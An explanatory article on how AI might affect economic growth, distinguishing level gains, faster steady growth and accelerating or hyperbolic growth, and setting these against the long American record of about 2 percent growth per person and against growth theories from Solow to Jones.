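# Economic growth and AI: higher output, faster growth and accelerating growth, measured against the historical record

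## What is the difference between higher output, faster growth and accelerating growth?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about two percent a year since 1870. Economists, investors and technology companies now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve on that record, but they use the word "growth" for three separate predictions. Some mean that output will be higher than it would have been without AI. Others mean that output will grow at a faster, steady rate from now on. A few mean that the growth rate itself will keep rising. The three predictions can imply similar levels of output after ten years, but levels that differ more than tenfold after fifty.

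### Measuring output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that labour and property within a country produce, usually over a year. This definition follows the *Glossary* (2016) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts. GDP includes only final goods and services to avoid double counting, so the flour that a bakery buys counts only as part of the bread. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so if every price doubles and nothing else changes, real GDP stays the same.

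"Output" here means real GDP per person, the usual measure of living standards, and "total output" means real GDP before dividing by population. Output per person grows at roughly the growth rate of total output minus that of population. If total output grows by 3 percent in a year and population by 1 percent, output per person grows by about 2 percent. A country's total output can therefore grow quickly while the average resident gains little, if its population is also growing quickly.

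Labour productivity is a narrower measure, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines as real output per hour worked. The BLS lists new technology, better skills, better management and more capital among the things that raise it. Output per person equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person. So if many people retire, output per person can be held down while productivity rises, and if employment rises, output per person can grow while productivity falls.

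Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all the measured inputs together. If a bakery installs a second oven and each baker turns out more bread, labour productivity has risen, but TFP has risen only if the extra bread exceeds what the extra oven would account for. In the decomposition that BLS uses, growth in labour productivity equals growth in capital per unit of labour, weighted by capital's share of costs, plus growth in TFP. Economists treat TFP as the closest available proxy for technology, but they measure its growth as a residual, the output growth left over after subtracting the contribution of the inputs.

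In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume a "no-AI path" on which total American GDP grows by 2 percent a year. Growth in the labour force contributes 0.33 points of that, and growth in output per worker contributes the other 1.67. Of the 1.67, TFP growth contributes 1 point, and the rest comes from workers having more capital to work with. With these shares, one extra point of TFP growth adds about 1.7 points to growth in output per worker once investment has caught up, so a forecast stated in TFP looks smaller than the same forecast stated in GDP.

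### Percentages of percentages

When growth goes from 2 to 3 percent a year, it rises by one percentage point, which is a 50 percent increase. A careless reader can confuse the two figures.

In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) give a good example of faster growth. If AI makes the people whose work drives productivity growth 20 percent more productive, productivity that was growing at 2 percent a year will grow 20 percent faster, at 2.4 percent. That adds only 0.4 percentage points a year and leaves the economy about 4 percent larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been (they say 5). As they point out, the business cycle would usually hide a gain this small in any single year.

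The opposite mistake is to treat a change in level as a change in the growth rate. Wachter and Wachter, in a 2026 working paper on AI and growth, describe an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu as a rise in TFP of about "0.7 percentage points over ten years". TFP is a level, so the rise should be given in percent. A gain of 0.7 percent over ten years adds about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. A reader who took the phrase to mean an extra 0.7 points every year would overstate the effect tenfold.

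### Compounding and the ratio scale

Growth at a steady rate compounds, because each year's increase is a percentage of a larger base. A handy rule gives the doubling time: divide 70 by the growth rate in percent. At 2 percent a year output doubles in about 35 years, at 3 percent in about 23. The rule drifts at high rates. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, cites 30 percent a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth. There the rule gives 2.3 years and the true answer is 2.6. (The textbook chapter CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* has the error running the other way, but the rule gives too short a time at high rates, not too long.)

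On an ordinary graph, an economy growing at a constant 2 percent a year traces a curve that bends upward, so its growth seems to be accelerating. On a ratio scale, equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 10,000 to 20,000. Steady growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. Growth is accelerating only if the line on this scale bends upward.

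### Level, slope and bend

Plotting the natural logarithm of output has the same effect as using a ratio scale, and it lets us state all three predictions exactly. We use y for output and t for time in years.

- The level is ln y, the height of the line.
- The growth rate, g, is the slope of the line.
- Acceleration is the change in that slope over time.

A level effect raises output by a fixed percentage without changing its long-run growth rate. The Brookings working paper *Generative AI at the crossroads* uses the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while electric lighting spread. Once everyone who wanted bulbs had them, the boost to growth faded, but output per hour remained at its higher level.

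That temporary boost causes much of the confusion. Growth is faster while output rises to a higher level, so a forecast that AI will "add a point to growth over the next decade" may describe only a one-time increase in the level of output, spread over ten years.

A growth effect makes the line steeper. The slope rises once, say from 2 to 3 percent, and stays there, so the gap from the old path widens without limit. Acceleration curves the line upward because the slope keeps rising. Newspapers call any pickup in growth an acceleration, and economists do too. Baily and colleagues write of "a significant acceleration in economic growth", but their scenario has a single step of one percentage point, which is a growth effect in the terms used here. They mention true acceleration only briefly, when they say that AI that improves AI could act on "the growth rate of the growth rate".

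### Two meanings of "growth of growth"

"Accelerating growth" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that the growth rate rises by fixed steps, such as from 2 percent this year to 2.2 percent next year and 2.4 percent the year after. It can also mean that the growth rate rises with output itself, so that growth makes the economy richer, which makes it grow faster still. This second pattern is called hyperbolic growth.

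To see why, let the growth rate depend on output as follows, where y₀ and g₀ are the starting values:

g = g₀ (y / y₀)^e

The number e measures the strength of the feedback (it is not the base of natural logarithms). When output rises by 1 percent, the growth rate rises by about e percent of its current value. When e is zero, there is no feedback and growth is steady.

Output grows at rate g, so the growth rate itself grows at rate e times g. In symbols, dg/dt = e g². It is easier to follow the reciprocal, 1/g, which falls by exactly e every year:

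1/g = 1/g₀ − e t

Turning this back over gives the growth rate at any date:

g = g₀ / (1 − e g₀ t)

The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(e g₀). At that date the growth rate, and output with it, becomes infinite.

The result is easier to understand in terms of doubling times. The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by g, so it too falls by a fixed amount each year. If growth starts at 2 percent, where doubling takes about 35 years, and e is about 2.9, the doubling time implied by the current growth rate falls by two years each year and reaches zero after about 17 years. The first actual doubling of output takes nearly 15 years, the next about two years, and the one after that about three months.

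The blow-up date depends heavily on e. With e equal to 1 and the same starting rate, the blow-up comes in year 50. Output starts at 100 and reaches only 125 after ten years, compared with 122 without feedback, so weak hyperbolic growth can look like steady growth for a long time.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) names the two patterns. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth that rises by fixed steps is Type I. The paper's own example of Type I is an economy in which machines perform every task of production and technology keeps improving. The growth rate there eventually rises by a roughly constant percentage each year, which is faster than fixed steps, but output still never becomes infinite at a finite date.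 The paper's equation for Type II has the same form as the one above, with the stock of ideas in place of output.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) illustrates the difference between steady and accelerating growth with robots that build robots. If each robot always builds the same number of new ones per year, the robot population grows at a constant rate, possibly a very high one. If the robots also become better at building, the growth rate itself rises. In the paper's example, the population doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Very fast growth and accelerating growth are therefore separate claims, since an economy could jump to growing 20 percent a year and stay at that rate.

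One can take the hyperbolic equation seriously without believing in infinite output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier version of the same survey, observe that basic physics rules out both a Type II explosion and eternal growth at any steady rate. The practical question is whether the economy could follow a hyperbolic curve for a while, until land, energy or some other limit takes hold. The blow-up date is best read as the date by which the equation must have stopped describing the economy.

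### Four paths through the same point

Take an economy with output of 100 that would otherwise grow at 2 percent a year, compounding continuously. Without any change it reaches 122 in year 10 and 272 in year 50. Now consider four ways in which AI might alter its course:

- (a) a level gain of 10.5 percent, which arrives evenly over ten years and then stops growing
- (b) growth of 3 percent a year for ever
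- (c) a growth rate that starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.2 points every year
- (d) hyperbolic growth from 2 percent, with e at about 2.9

| Year | No change | (a) Level gain | (b) Faster steady growth | (c) Rate rising by steps | (d) Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111 | 116 | 116 | 113 | 113 |
| 10 | 122 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 15 | 135 | 149 | 157 | 169 | about 200 |
| 20 | 149 | 165 | 182 | 223 | past the blow-up |
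| 50 | 272 | 300 | 448 | about 3,310 | past the blow-up |

All four paths reach 135 in year 10, so a forecast that output will be 35 percent higher in ten years, or 10.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, doesn't distinguish between them. By year 50, people are about a tenth richer than they would have been without AI on path (a) and about twelve times richer on path (c), while path (d) stopped making sense around year 17.

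Paths (a) and (b) are the same for the first ten years. A gain of 10.5 percent spread evenly over a decade adds one percentage point to growth each year, so even perfectly precise output data could not distinguish the two paths before year 10. They differ in what happens when the gain runs out, and a forecaster can know that in advance only from a theory of where the gain comes from.

Acceleration can be detected a little sooner. Paths (c) and (d) lag behind the other two at first, then catch up, and by year 10 they are growing at 4 percent and nearly 5 percent. Path (b) is growing at 3 percent, and path (a) has just dropped back to 2 percent. In a smooth economy, the current growth rate would therefore be a better guide to the future than the level of output. In real economies, recessions and recoveries can change growth by more than the differences between these paths.

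Baily and colleagues drew a similar comparison in 2023. In their baseline, productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year. One alternative adds an 18 percent gain in the level of productivity over ten years, and another adds the same gain plus a permanent extra percentage point of annual growth. The two alternatives are hard to tell apart in the early years. After twenty years, on their assumptions, productivity is about 59 percent above its starting point with the level gain alone and about 93 percent above it with both. Most of the benefit from the extra point of growth comes after the period that most forecasts cover.

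### Turning a level into a rate

Many predictions are about the level of output, for example that it will double by some date or that AI will make the economy a certain percentage larger. To compare them with the historical record, one has to convert them into annual growth rates. One divides the final level by the starting level, raises the result to the power 1/n, where n is the number of years, and subtracts one. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 2^(1/15) − 1, or about 4.7 percent a year.

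Dividing total growth by the number of years greatly overstates the annual growth rate over long periods because it ignores compounding. In an example from CORE Econ, China's output per person rose by 814 percent between 1960 and 2010. Dividing by fifty gives about 16 percent a year, but the compound rate was 4.5 percent. An average rate also doesn't show how growth varied over the period. At a steady 4.5 percent, China's output per person would have doubled in under 16 years, but the first doubling took 22 years and the second took 13.

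The conversion also works in the other direction, which can make an abstract rate easier to picture. Rinehart quotes the economist Matt Clancy as saying that ten years of growth at 20 percent a year would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth century's 2 percent.

"Output will double in 15 years" means that output will reach twice today's level, which requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. "AI will double output within 15 years" may instead mean that output will reach twice what it would have been without AI. If output would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, reaching twice that level in 15 years requires growth of 6.8 percent a year.

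Timing matters as much. Suppose a forecaster expects output to double in 15 years but expects AI to make little difference at first. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must average 6.1 percent over the remaining ten. If it stays at 2 percent for ten years, it must average 10.4 percent over the last five. A forecaster who keeps the same target and date while growth stays at 2 percent is therefore making a bolder claim each year.

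Growth accelerates in the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues model, though they do not assign a probability to it. GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI path. If that gap opened evenly from 2024, the model's base year, it would require less than five extra percentage points of growth a year. But almost all of it opens after 2027, and by 2030 the economy is growing at 15 percent a year.

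## How steady has growth of two percent a year been?

Output per person in the United States was about twenty times higher in 2025 than in 1870. Growth averaged a little under 2 percent a year, but it was well above that in some periods and well below it in others.

The growth rates in the table are approximate. For years before 1929, the table uses the estimates of Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose work the Maddison Project continues. From 1929, when the official American accounts begin, it uses those accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes.

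| Period | Output per person, percent a year | Total output, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1913–1950 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 2004–2019 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Growth has been steady in the sense that fast and slow periods have roughly cancelled out, though output per person grew twice as fast in the best of these periods as in the worst. At each later date that divides the table, actual output per person was within about 10 percent of the level it would have reached by growing 2 percent a year from 1870.

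### A forecast from 1929

A line fitted to the whole record will always look good because it was chosen to match that record, so a harder test is to fit the line to early data and see how well it predicts the rest. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is too high, but only by about 5 percent. In Jones's data, growth averaged 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards.

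Charles Jones, now at Stanford, was arguing against theories in which a lasting rise in investment, schooling or research makes growth permanently faster. Many of these had risen a great deal without growth speeding up. He still uses the picture in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), which compare American income per person since about 1880 with a line rising 2.0 percent a year. Because the line covers the whole period, this version describes the past and isn't a forecast.

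Judged by yearly growth rates alone, Jones's 1995 exercise rules out less than the graph suggests. Jones compared average growth in 1880–1929 with average growth in 1950–1987 and found a difference of about 0.1 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. Annual growth varies so much that the test could have missed even a doubling of the underlying rate.

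That interval is probably too wide, because the calculation ignores the possibility that good years offset earlier bad ones. If output tends to return to its trend, the swings partly cancel, and a long average is more reliable than the interval implies.

### Why the Depression and the war barely moved the trend

Between 1929 and 1933 American output per person fell by almost 30 percent. By 1944 it was nearly 80 percent above its 1929 level. It fell at about the same annual rate from 1929 to 1933 as it rose from 1933 to 1944, more than 8 percent a year, so neither period is a good guide to the trend.

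The Depression left factories idle and people out of work, but it did not destroy most of the machines, skills and technical knowledge that determined how much the country could produce. As demand recovered, firms reopened factories and rehired workers, and output grew much faster than usual until the slack was gone. The war then pushed output above its normal path, with long hours and millions of extra workers, and most of that excess disappeared after 1945. In standard growth theory, investment also moves output back towards its old path, though more slowly, because new capital earns a high return when an economy has too little capital for its technology.

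Averaging over long periods also makes growth look steadier, because even a large loss of income lowers the average only slightly. If output is still 10 percent below its earlier path sixty years after a slump, average growth over those sixty years is less than 0.2 percentage points lower.

Recovery isn't guaranteed, however. Output per person resumed growing after the financial crisis of 2008, but in 2025 it was still about 15 percent below the level implied by the average growth rate of 1950 to 2007. Jones's exercise, if started in 2007, would so far have produced an error three times as large in less than a third of the time.

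### The price index problem

Real output is spending at current prices divided by a price index, so if the index overstates inflation by half a percentage point a year, measured real growth will be too low by about the same amount.

The statistics for early years are thin. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), which carries the Maddison Project's figures, no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900. The notes include doubts about even Britain's price data for 1908 to 1950, when two world wars brought waves of inflation and large swings in relative prices.

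The American figures have a similar weakness in the middle of the record. From 1929 to 1950, output per person grew about 1.6 percent a year in Maddison's series and about 2.4 percent in the current BEA accounts. One reason for the difference is that older accounts valued every year's output at the prices of a single later year. This method understates growth in earlier decades, because the goods whose production grew fastest tend to be those that became cheap, and later prices give them little weight. The BEA now updates the weights every year.

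Growth from 1929 to 1987 was about 2.3 percent a year in the current accounts, compared with 1.75 percent in Jones's data. With the current figure, the imaginary 1929 forecaster's prediction would have been roughly a quarter too low instead of 5 percent too high. Growth per person averaged about 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and about 2.1 percent from 1929 to 2025.

So the record is compatible with a small increase in the growth rate at some point in the last century. A lasting increase of a full percentage point would be much easier to detect, because if it had begun in 1950, output in 2025 would have been more than twice as high as the old trend implied.

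### Looking for breaks

To test formally whether a growth rate has changed, statisticians first have to determine whether output returns to a trend after a shock. If every shock instead moves output permanently, the series has a unit root, and its past average growth rate is little help in predicting its future level.

Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, tested 16 rich countries with annual data up to 1989. For most countries the figures for output per person start in 1870. They allowed each country one break, at which output could jump to a new level, change its growth rate, or do both. With y for the logarithm of output, the equation is:

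change in y = μ + θ·D + β·t + γ·D·t + α·(last year's y) + recent changes in y + error

D is zero up to the break and one after it. A negative α pulls output back towards its trend. The trend growth rate is −β/α before the break and −(β + γ)/α after it. The program tries every possible break year and keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence against a unit root. This search makes a false finding more likely, so the test requires stronger evidence than usual.

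For American output per person, the chosen break year is 1929. The estimates are β = 0.0090, γ = 0.0023 and α = −0.54, which give trend growth of 1.67 percent a year before the break and 2.09 percent after it. Taken literally, these estimates reject a constant growth rate even for the United States. But some of the later growth was recovery from the Depression. Output per person returned to its old path in 1940 and grew 1.90 percent a year from then to 1989, close to the rate before 1929.

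Most other countries look very different:

| Country | Break year | Trend growth before the break, percent a year | Growth after regaining the old path, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1929 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Canada | 1928 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Britain | 1918 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Australia | 1927 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| France | 1939 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Japan | 1944 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

The result in the Australian row is less certain, because the test could not rule out a unit root there. Across the countries that fell below their old growth path and later regained it, growth afterwards averaged more than double the old rate. Ben-David and Papell concluded that constant growth was a poor description of most rich countries. They suggested that great upheavals had broken up entrenched interest groups, allowing faster growth.

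Much of it has a simpler explanation. Their procedure treats recovery as complete once a country returns to its own pre-war path, but a country could do that and still be far behind the United States, with decades of copying left to do. Western Europe and Japan after 1950 fit this well. The data also end in 1989, so a single average covers both the fast post-war years and the slowdown that followed. In *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (1998) allowed two breaks and found that about half of the countries had slowed after their post-war break. Most were still growing faster than before their first break.

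Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, tested whether long-run growth is constant, using more than 139 years of data. They sorted countries into three groups: those whose output follows one straight line, those whose line shifts up or down but keeps its slope, and those whose slope changes. Only the United States and Canada fell into the first group. Three other members of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, fell into the second. The growth rate changed in the other eleven of the sixteen countries, seven OECD members and four Asian countries.

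### One leader at a time

The steady record is that of the United States and Canada. Growth in a country behind the technological frontier can speed up sharply when it starts to adopt techniques already used elsewhere, then slow as the country catches up. The country at the frontier has no such techniques to adopt, so its growth depends on how quickly new ones appear.

Britain led the world in output per person before the United States did. In the Maddison Project's revised figures, reproduced by Our World in Data, the two countries were level in 1880 and the United States was 26 percent ahead by 1907–09. Britain's output per person grew only about 1 percent a year in its last decades at or near the front, and grew faster in the twentieth century, after Britain had lost the lead. So leading the world does not by itself produce 2 percent growth.

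Australia is another apparent exception. It was among the richest countries in 1870, but its output per person then barely grew for decades. Its early wealth relied heavily on gold and wool, so perhaps it was never at the technological frontier. But a rule that needs such exceptions has little support. Since about 1900 the frontier has mostly meant the United States, so the evidence for steady 2 percent growth is essentially one long series.

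### Other measures of growth

Growth looks less steady than in that series when it is measured by output per hour. In the BLS figures, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. It then grew about 3 percent a year until 2004 and about 1.5 percent a year from 2004 to 2019.

After 1973, growth in output per person slowed less than growth in output per hour because people worked more hours on average. Women entered paid employment in large numbers, and the baby-boom generation reached working age. In the two decades before that, the same generation had been children, who added to the population but not to output. Growth in output per person was therefore steady partly because of a demographic coincidence. Hours per person cannot rise forever, and an ageing population is now reducing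 them.

TFP growth has been even less steady. In private business, TFP grew by around 2 percent a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War and by around half a percent a year from 1973 to 1995. If TFP measures technology, then technical progress slowed by three quarters while growth in output per person dipped only modestly.

Growth has slowed most clearly in total output, which grew by nearly 4 percent a year before 1913, by 4 percent from 1950 to 1973, and by 2 percent from 2004 to 2019. A large part of the slowdown comes from population growth, which fell from about 2 percent a year in the late nineteenth century to about 0.8 percent from 2004 to 2019.

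### The official baselines in 2026

Most official forecasts are for total output, so "2 percent growth" in a government projection is not the same as the historical 2 percent, which is per person. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, published its latest ten-year outlook in February 2026. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and then by an average of 1.8 percent a year through 2036.

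Federal Reserve policymakers publish estimates of the economy's longer-run growth rate. The median estimate was 2.0 percent in 2015 and 1.8 percent throughout 2025, according to FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* (2025). It returned to 2.0 percent in March 2026, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*, and was unchanged in June, according to Yardeni Research. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.0 percent as the typical medium-run baseline among government agencies and private forecasters, and 1.7 percent as the typical long-run baseline.

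These numbers are low compared with those in the table above mainly because the labour force has almost stopped growing. The Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026) shows the potential labour force growing by about 2.5 to 3 percent a year during the 1970s, with growth slowing in most decades since. If output per worker grows by 1.7 percent a year, total growth is 4.2 percent when the labour force grows by 2.5 percent, and 2.0 percent when it grows by 0.3 percent.

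CBO attributes the slow growth of the labour supply to an ageing population and changes in immigration policy. It expects the population to rise from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, which is less than 0.15 percent a year. From 2030, it expects deaths to exceed births and all population growth to come from immigration. CBO also expects the economy's potential growth to slow from 2.1 percent a year in 2026–2030 to 1.8 percent in 2031–2036, which it attributes to weaker productivity growth.

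With so little population growth, total growth of 1.8 percent still means about 1.6 percent per person. In 1950–1973, when the U.S. population grew by about 1.5 percent a year, the same total growth would have meant only about 0.3 percent per person.

The CBO baseline already includes some AI. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the baseline's productivity growth over 2026–2036, so a forecaster who adds a full AI effect will count a little of it twice. The Trump administration, by comparison, expects total growth of 3.0 percent a year. On CBO's population figures, that would mean well over 2.5 percent per person, faster than in any period in the table, including 1950 to 1973.

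## Why did electricity and computers not raise the growth rate for good?

Electricity, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and personal computers did not permanently move growth in American output per person away from about 2 percent a year. The American record begins in the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was only starting to experiment with electric lighting. Fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and city life, and the other inventions followed, as Charles Jones recounts in an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

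According to growth theory, most improvements raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. It is less clear why growth has kept returning to a rate close to 2 percent for so long.

### Solow: more saving, higher output, same growth

In Robert Solow's 1956 model, people save a fixed share of output and invest it in machines and buildings, while a fixed share of existing capital wears out each year. The workforce and technology grow at steady rates, which the model takes as given. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, because there are fewer workers to run each machine.

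Suppose capital earns a third of all income, the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology adds 2 percent a year to output per worker, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. For capital to keep pace with output, gross investment must equal 8 percent of the capital stock each year (1 + 2 + 5). If people save 20 percent of output, capital settles at 0.20/0.08, or 2.5 times annual output.

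Now let the saving rate rise to 25 percent and stay there. At first investment exceeds 8 percent of the capital stock, so capital grows faster than output. But a bigger stock needs more upkeep, and the process stops when capital reaches 0.25/0.08, or about 3.1 times annual output. With z for the ratio of capital to annual output, s for the saving rate and α for capital's share of income, the equation is:

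dz/dt = (1 − α)(s − 0.08 z)

Since 1 − α is two thirds, the ratio closes 5.3 percent of its remaining gap each year, so half the gap closes in 13 years.

| Years after saving rises | Growth of output per worker, percent a year | Output per worker compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | no change |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5 percent higher |
| 20 | 2.2 | 8 percent higher |
| 50 | 2.0 | 11 percent higher |
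| Long run | 2.0 | 12 percent higher |

A single invention works in much the same way. If it raises TFP by 10 percent, output rises by 10 percent at once. People then save the same share of a larger output, so capital builds up with the same 13-year half-life, and output ends about 15 percent above its old path. Growth stays slightly above 2 percent for a few decades and then returns to 2 percent.

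So in Solow's model, neither an investment boom nor a one-off invention changes the long-run growth rate. But the model doesn't explain the 2 percent growth rate, which follows from an assumption about technology.

### Lucas and Romer: ways to make growth permanently faster

Robert Lucas distinguished growth effects from level effects in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (1988). He also proposed a model in which time spent learning has a growth effect. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses an equation that covers both possibilities:

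dh/dt = u h^ψ − δ h

Here h is a person's skill, u is the share of time spent learning, and δ is the rate at which skills fade. If ψ is less than one, more schooling raises skill to a higher level, where it stops growing. Lucas assumed that ψ is exactly one, in which case enough schooling makes skill grow for ever, and more schooling makes it grow faster.

Jones sees essentially no evidence for that assumption. It would mean that a child whose parents have twice as much skill learns twice as much in each hour of school. American growth also did not speed up as people stayed in school longer.

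Paul Romer's 1990 model starts from a special property of ideas. A million workers need a million laptops, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once someone has written it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per head. In a simplified version of the model, researchers add to the stock, A, as follows:

dA/dt = θ R A

R is the number of researchers and θ measures their productivity. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, θR. If a million researchers generate growth of 2 percent a year, two million generate 4 percent a year for as long as they keep working. A tool that made every researcher twice as productive would also double growth, because it would double θ. If this model were right, electricity and computers should have made growth permanently faster.

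In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones objected that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold since 1950, while productivity growth had not risen.

### Why doubling research raises only the level

Jones's remedy was to loosen one assumption. Romer's equation makes each researcher's output of new ideas proportional to the ideas that already exist. Jones let the data decide how strong that link is:

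dA/dt = R^λ A^φ

The exponent λ allows for duplication. If it is less than one, doubling the number of researchers yields less than twice as many ideas, because some researchers make the same discoveries. The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. Past ideas make new ones easier to find if φ is positive and harder to find if it is negative, perhaps because researchers found the easy ideas first. Romer's model is the special case where φ equals one.

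Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives long-run growth:

g = λn / (1 − φ)

In this theory, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Since researchers cannot outnumber the population, their number cannot grow faster than the population forever. Economists call the theory "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the theory doesn't explain. The relevant population is that of all the countries doing research, because ideas cross borders. Jones points out, for example, that nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only through the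 ideas of its own researchers.

Suppose λ is 1, φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year. The stock of ideas then grows by 1 percent a year. Now suppose the number of researchers doubles overnight and keeps growing by 3 percent a year. The last column of the table shows the same doubling in Romer's model, where a constant number of researchers had been producing growth of 1 percent a year.

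| Years after research doubles | Growth of ideas with φ = −2, percent a year | Extra ideas with φ = −2 | Extra ideas in Romer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | none | none |
| 10 | 1.6 | 8 percent | 11 percent |
| 25 | 1.3 | 15 percent | 28 percent |
| 50 | 1.1 | 21 percent | 65 percent |
| 100 | 1.0 | 25 percent | 172 percent |

With φ at −2, the gain levels off at about 26 percent, since the cube root of two is about 1.26. After ten years, the two models still produce similar results.

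The same arithmetic applies to inventions that help researchers. A computer that doubles every researcher's productivity has the same effect in this equation as doubling the number of researchers, so it raises the stock of ideas by 26 percent in the long run and leaves growth at 1 percent. To raise growth permanently, computers would have to keep effective research effort growing at a faster rate.

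How long the boost lasts depends on φ. In Jones's calculations, growth that starts at 2 percent takes 14 years to fall halfway back to 1 percent if φ is −2, and 203 years if φ is 0.8. In the 203-year case, nobody alive at the start of the boost could tell it from a permanent one.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates research productivity by dividing the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) by research effort. For the whole economy, it measures research effort as spending on research divided by the wages of skilled workers. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose by a factor of 23 while TFP growth declined, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41, or by half every 13 years.

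Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as at the start. In his slides for *A.I. & Economic Growth* (2025), Jones compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

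Relative to how much the technology improved, the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown most slowly in chips. Chip density rose more than a millionfold for an 18-fold increase in research effort, which implies a φ of about 0.8. Each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15 percent. For the whole economy, φ is about −2 if λ is 1, so each doubling of TFP multiplies the effort needed to sustain a given growth rate by eight. The required effort rises even more steeply for corn and soybeans, where estimates of φ are around −5 or −6.

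These estimates rest on weak measurements of research. Official figures miss much inventive work, such as starting a new kind of firm, and Jones himself suspects an undercount. If companies now count as research some work they used to do without calling it that, true effort has risen less than 23-fold. But in Romer's model a 23-fold rise in research raises the growth rate 23-fold, so the undercount would have to have shrunk enormously for the model to fit the data.

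Another group of models allows for lasting growth effects by assuming that the number of products grows with the number of researchers. Research effort per product then stays constant, and so does growth. Bloom and colleagues tested this in individual crops, technologies and firms. Almost everywhere, research effort on the same product rose while its rate of improvement did not, which counts against the models.

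### Sources of growth that will run out

If φ is −2, the 1 percent annual growth that Jones assumes for the American labour force would by itself give long-run economic growth of only about a third of a percent a year. In his account, the rest of the 2 percent annual growth since 1950 came from changes that raise the level of output but cannot continue indefinitely.

| Source of growth in output per person since 1950 | Percentage points a year |
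|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better matching of people and resources to jobs and firms | 0.3 |
| A larger share of the workforce in research | 0.7 |
| Growth of the workforce, and so of the number of researchers | 0.3 |

Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to about 13 by the end of the century, or nearly one year per decade. If each year of school raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, that adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. But high-school and college graduation rates have flattened since the 1990s. The employed share of the population rose from about 55 percent in 1950 to about 62 percent, and it cannot exceed 100 percent.

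The figure for better matching comes mostly from research on falling discrimination. As law firms, hospitals and universities began to hire women and Black Americans they would once have turned away, more people worked in the jobs they were best at. Jones says he has merely "penciled in" 0.3 points for this, and other evidence suggests that matching within manufacturing got worse.

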